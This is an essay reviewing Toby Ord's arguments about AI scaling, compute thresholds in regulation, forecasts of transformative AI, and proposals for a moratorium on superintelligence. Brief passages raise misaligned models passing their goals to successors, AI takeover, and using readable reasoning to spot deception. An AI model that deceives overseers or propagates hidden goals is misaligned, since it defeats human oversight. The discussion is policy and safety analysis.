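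The best reply comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Longer tasks naturally take more compute, just as they take a person more time, so Redwood's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* counts a gain as inference scaling only when the cost rises as a fraction of what a human would charge. If an agent used to do one-hour jobs for $5 and now does ten-hour jobs for $50, its bill has risen tenfold but it is as good value as before. A second post states its conclusion in its title, *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, and a comment there suggests an easy check, which is whether costs are doubling faster than time horizons. Redwood's argument is a strong objection to extending the Sonnet result to agents, but it has much less force for the fixed exam questions Ord used for Sonnet, because those stayed the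 same size.

### Did pre-training stall?

Ord wrote in October 2025 that the growth of pre-training had ended. His main evidence was GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the compute of GPT-4. News reports said OpenAI was disappointed with it, and the company released it quietly and soon announced plans to retire it. Ord told 80,000 Hours that there was "a kink in the curve", but acknowledged that it was hard to measure and that others disagreed.

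Much better evidence arrived on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's own measurements of prediction error in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this error is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word), so lower scores are better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

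Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, takes the data as proof that pre-training never plateaued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and a huge improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. By this account, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. The exception is GPT-4.5, which scores about the same as the much later GPT-5.5.

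This fits Ord's description of those years well, at least for OpenAI, but not the idea that the trend had ended. Probably the simplest explanation comes from the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026), who writes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of saved-up research at once. If so, Ord mistook one company's engineering trouble for a limit of the method. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published Anthropic's figures, which also show the error falling over time.

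Ord suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data. An artefact could help or hurt Ord's case. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and if the graph does not correct for this, it may hide real progress in the years when Ord thought there was none. The test data also come from OpenAI's own codebase. If OpenAI's recent models wrote some of that code, newer models might predict it unusually well, which would make the 2026 improvement look bigger than it was.

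The graph plots error against time, so even an accurate version would not settle what Ord said about returns to compute. Testing *The Scaling Paradox* requires plotting error against training compute instead, which Raschka would like to see. Companies can also reduce error without buying more compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

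The new figures illustrate Ord's paradox. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct token from about 40% to 47%. By the 2020 formula, this would take about 37 times the compute, although that formula was fitted to different text and is only a rough guide here. The gain in prediction was small for so much compute, but the resulting model could do important new mathematics.

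### Faster progress

Ord's claim that the gains from RL that took little compute were ending is harder to test, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use for RL. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training error but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, with much of the gain coming from RL. That confirms how much the later stages contributed in 2024 and 2025, but it doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of longer reasoning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equally good pre-training, capabilities improved 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier. Roughly half of the progress therefore seems to have come from outside pre-training, though Ivanov is unsure whether this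 applies to the leading closed models.

The hardest evidence for Ord to accommodate is about the overall speed of progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models faster than it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate for all developers together was 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

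Another reading of these results fits Ord's argument better. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the pace of improvement in OpenAI's models similarly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 could be the same gain from RL, arriving a year later. The speedup would then be a one-off for each company, as Ord's argument implies, but Anthropic would also have had more left to gain from low-compute RL than he expected.

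Ord's essays are about how much improvement a company gets from more compute. They leave open how much it can get from better data, better algorithms or AI systems that help with the research, and he never said that AI progress would stop. He did make two claims about progress as a whole. He said in October 2025 that poor returns to RL lengthen the time until transformative AI, and in his forum comment he expected a slight slowdown "this year". If that meant 2026, which seems likely, the slowdown has not happened. The claim about timelines is still open. His 2026 essay on timelines gives a median date of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred, which is so wide that almost any rate of progress in 2026 would have been compatible with it.

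## What does Ord now want governments to do about AI?

Ord's essays on scaling bear on regulation because many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites the European Union's AI Act, which set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and an American executive order, which set one of 10^26. Ord worried that a company could stay below both thresholds and still get a more powerful system by using more compute each time it ran the model.

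He used a rule of thumb in which ten times more inference improves a model about as much as 10^0.7, or roughly five, times more pre-training. Under this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and run with 10,000 times the usual inference performs like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, or roughly 10^27. Neither threshold applies to it. It would need only about 27 times the usual inference to match a model at the EU threshold, and about 720 times to match one at the American threshold.

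The research behind the rule gave a range of 0.5 to 1, so the answer could be from 10^26 to 10^28. Ord also acknowledged that many ways of using extra inference stop helping long before a factor of 10,000. But the laboratories were improving them quickly, and a company could afford a huge increase in inference if it needed it for only a few important tasks.

Regulators could try to count inference as well. Ord thought this would be difficult, because the danger of a model would then depend on how each customer used it. He tentatively suggested a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning.

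### Do compute thresholds still work?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Training compute is fairly easy to measure before a model's release, so regulators can use it to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, then use other evidence to decide what the company must do. This is a good answer to the complaint that compute is a crude measure of danger, but not to Ord's objection, because a model that falls below the threshold never gets the closer look.

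| Rule | Threshold | Compute that counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Training, including fine-tuning and making synthetic data | Duties for these models began in August 2025 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Training | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Training, including later fine-tuning and RL | Took effect in January 2026 |
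| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Training | The governor signed it in December 2025 |

None of these counts the compute that customers use. The EU partly addresses this, because the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach justify it.

The thresholds have probably held up better than Ord feared. His example assumed that pre-training would stay near the level of GPT-4, but it did not. Companies that keep training larger models will cross the threshold however much inference they add. Someone could still stay below it by taking a smaller model and spending heavily on a few dangerous tasks. In July 2026 Ord said in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong* that he was still "a bit of a fan" of thresholds, because they are easier than most limits to write into law and inspect.

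Some other effects he expected from inference scaling are reassuring. A company that has just trained a model can use the same chips to run copies of it, perhaps millions at once. If each copy needs 100 times the inference, the company can run only 1% as many, so the model's immediate impact is smaller. The first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace, which would give researchers time to study them and show them to world leaders. Stolen models and models with downloadable weights would be worth less, since whoever obtained them would still have to pay to run them. But companies can spread inference across many sites, which would make it harder for governments to track advanced AI by watching the largest data centres.

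### What happens inside the laboratory

Companies can also use inference compute as part of training. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind described in 2017. It started with a neural network that had random settings. For any position, the network gave a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. DeepMind then repeated two steps:

1. **Search.** The program played 25,000 games against itself, running the network thousands of times to look ahead through moves and replies. This was slow, but it produced better moves than the network did alone.
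2. **Distillation.** DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of the search directly, so that its first guess improved. The next round of search started from this better network.

Within 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, its rating with search was 5,185, while the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Without search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a professional.

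A company could try the same with a language model by letting it reason at length, training it to reach the same answers directly, and repeating. Ord did not know whether this would work. It might stall early, or succeed only in subjects like mathematics where a computer can check the answers. If it did work, a company could make its best model much more capable without anyone outside knowing. Ord noted that the EU's threshold requires oversight only when a company deploys the model. Regulators would have to guess how capable the best models were, and the public would have no chance to react until a far stronger system arrived. He therefore wanted governments to make companies disclose their current AI capabilities and their immediate plans to increase them.

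California now requires some of this. The largest developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic also told investors, in its stock-market filing, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. A company that never sells shares to the public would not have to make such a filing.

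### Planning without a date

How urgent these measures are depends on when transformative AI arrives, and Ord thinks the best short answer is that nobody knows. In *Broad Timelines*, he gives an 80% range of 3 to 100 years and about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years. He argues that people with a narrow range must assume that many well-informed people are wrong, including some with expertise they lack. Forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is well known for expecting advanced AI soon, but the forecast Ord quotes gave only a 27% chance of it by 2028.

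| Forecaster | What the forecast is for | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a human | 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

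These dates, all from Ord's essay, are for different milestones. AI could match the best experts some time before there were enough copies of it to double the pace of science. Ord's forecast also allows for people deciding not to build it. He told 80,000 Hours that this possibility alone gives at least a 10% chance that AGI, or roughly human-level AI, will not arrive by 2040, whereas many forecasters estimate only when companies could build it if nobody stopped them.

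Ord worries that ministers will treat "we don't know" as permission to pick whichever date suits them. He compares them to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. If some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect it in ten or more, the mayor needs an evacuation plan now and should also start on earthworks to divert the lava. Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for advanced AI arriving early, while people who already work on AI safety may do too little work that takes five years or more, such as founding a research field. He once decided against writing another book because it might come out too late. But if a book takes five years to have an effect, a one-in-five chance of being too late still leaves 80% of its expected value.

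He gave the same median in July, and these figures predate METR's November evidence of faster progress. Several forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Patel now expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans at almost everything, by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year.

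Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the opposite case using data from inside the companies. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times those in Google's. This is a good reason not to accept the shortest forecasts. But Ord argues that a forecast should reflect what informed people believe, and some of them have shortened their timelines a lot. By that standard, Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years now looks too low.

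Progress in mathematics has also been fast. In July Ord discussed an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He called it impressive, but said that mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking and invent new fields, and that AI had not shown it could do either. AI systems have since settled much more famous problems. According to Gowers, Jacob Tsimerman announced immediately after receiving a Fields Medal that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he saw little future in the kind of research he enjoyed. Ord had allowed that AI might soon prove theorems that would take people years, so the new proofs are consistent with his view, but his case for a long wait now depends more on the creative work that he thinks comes after proving.

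### Could AI research run away with itself?

The shortest forecasts depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. Ord thinks this could lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid and accelerating rise in AI's abilities, but probably won't. Research involves finding new ideas as well as writing code, and he told 80,000 Hours that even instant programming might not bring the date much closer. Even if AI replaced human researchers entirely, progress might level off as the systems became more complex.

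The November evidence counts against part of this. Tom Davidson, whose theoretical work Ord praises, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI is already much better at AI research than he had realised. He takes the doubling in speed as proof that extra AI labour can bring large gains despite a shortage of computing power for experiments. The shortage could still become a problem later, and Davidson considers an explosion "far from inevitable". That is compatible with Ord's general view, but not with his doubt that faster programming would make much difference.

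Ord sees several dangers even in a temporary speedup. AI may speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety. A misaligned model that helped design its successor could pass on its own goals. Society would also lose the chance to learn from smaller accidents, as it learned from accidents with early, slow cars. And the leading company could pull far ahead. Ord reports Davidson's rough guess that five years of progress might happen in one. A company that started a year behind could then end up about five years behind, measured at the earlier pace of progress, which gives everyone more reason to race.

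### A moratorium on superintelligence

Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers this word to "pause" because a pause ends by default when the time runs out, while a moratorium lasts until people decide to lift it. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months, but he took that pause to last until the effort on safety matched the stakes. He points out that a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million deaths in expectation, more than in the Second World War. He also thinks it would be illegitimate to build superintelligence against the wishes of most people on Earth, many of whom have never considered it.

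Ord says he does not know where the line should go. His suggestions include a ceiling on capabilities, a limit on how much they can rise each year, and a cap on the computing power that companies use to automate their own research. A panel of five judges could decide hard cases by majority. The cap on computing power is probably the most practical of these, because it would cover inference inside a few large companies and would not require monitoring every customer.

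Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, worried that a moratorium imposed too early would look like a false alarm and make a later one harder to get. Ord accepts that this could happen, but thinks it is at least as likely that a moratorium would become easier to keep as people got used to it and investors wrote off their losses. He adds that nobody can identify the ideal moment, and that governments might take a year to act on a call for a moratorium. Neither man has much evidence about which way public opinion would go, but Ord's point about delay is a strong reason to start early.

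Wiblin also asked about the chips that factories would keep making during a moratorium. When it ended, companies could use them to catch up very quickly, and more companies would be starting from the same point. Ord replied that governments could stop ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips, from making more of them. This would limit the growth of chip production, but existing factories would keep adding to the stock. It would also affect phones and ordinary computers, which use advanced chips too. Any limit on compute would also have to tighten over time, because the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, by the estimate Ord used in 2025.

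### Would China and the United States agree?

Ord thinks racing is a worse strategy than it looks, and this is his reply to the usual objection that neither the United States nor China will stop while the other might continue. If the United States were about to get a technology that could disarm China, China would have a strong reason to threaten nuclear war before the technology was ready. He compares racing to moving a queen in chess to a square where the opponent can take it, and hoping they won't notice.

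He also expects both governments to become more frightened. Early in 2020 he cancelled his American book tour because of Covid, and two weeks later the need to cancel was obvious to everyone. As AI systems get close to being able to take over, he thinks the danger will become obvious in the same way, and leaders who fear for their own children will negotiate seriously. Ord recognises that this depends on progress being gradual. In an intelligence explosion, the warning might come too late for a treaty.

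Ord suggests preventing cheating with chips that report their location, and he thinks people have barely begun to look for simpler methods. During the Cold War, he says, the superpowers sawed bombers in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. The United States and China could each bring a million advanced AI chips to Geneva, test each other's, then either destroy them all or give them to an international body for humanitarian work.

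This would prove how many chips each side had given up, but not how many it had kept. Equal cuts also favour the country with more chips. If one country has ten million chips and the other has two million, and each gives up a million, the larger country's advantage grows from five to one to nine to one. The smaller country would want proportional cuts, but those require an honest count of the chips, which the Geneva scheme was meant to avoid. Ord offered the scheme as a quick example and expects others to do better. It shows that some verification is possible, but a treaty would need much more.

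### Research that people refuse to do

Ord would not rely on treaties alone. Today's models mostly reason in readable English before they answer, which lets researchers look for signs of deception or bad intentions. He calls this an unplanned gift to safety. If someone published a method that made the reasoning unreadable and the models substantially more capable, he thinks it could be the worst research ever done.

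He wants the companies to agree not to develop such methods, and to build the agreement into industry standards. Each might promise not to go first, leaving it free to respond if a rival broke the rule. Many researchers already dislike the idea of developing them, and Ord thinks that changing what people want to do can be more effective than fighting their incentives. A century ago, many intellectuals expected eugenics to become normal once the science allowed it. Scientists have since gained much of that ability, but moral opposition has mostly stopped them from using it.

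The comparison is optimistic, because AI companies compete much harder than human cloners did. Wiblin worried that one rogue researcher could publish an easy method, after which every company would fear falling behind. Ord agreed that companies would say this, and that violations might be hard to detect. His best reply is that the likely reward is small, perhaps a halving of compute costs, which companies achieve every few months by other means. The norm could therefore hold for now, but would come under much more pressure if unreadable reasoning turned out to be far better.

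### How far American policy is from this

No American law limits how capable an AI system may become. The California and New York laws are mainly about transparency and safety procedures. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would go further by requiring federal testing before companies could release models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The bill would give the government some of the information Ord asked for in 2025, but it would not impose a moratorium.

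Some people in the industry have moved closer to Ord. In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Ferguson (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that companies must slow how fast they improve their models and coordinate with authoritarian governments where possible. Ferguson is suspicious of how suddenly nearly everyone agreed. Amodei's proposal resembles the speed limit on Ord's list. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. That is closer to a moratorium, because it has a condition instead of an end date. Ord would add the condition that most of humanity wants superintelligence.
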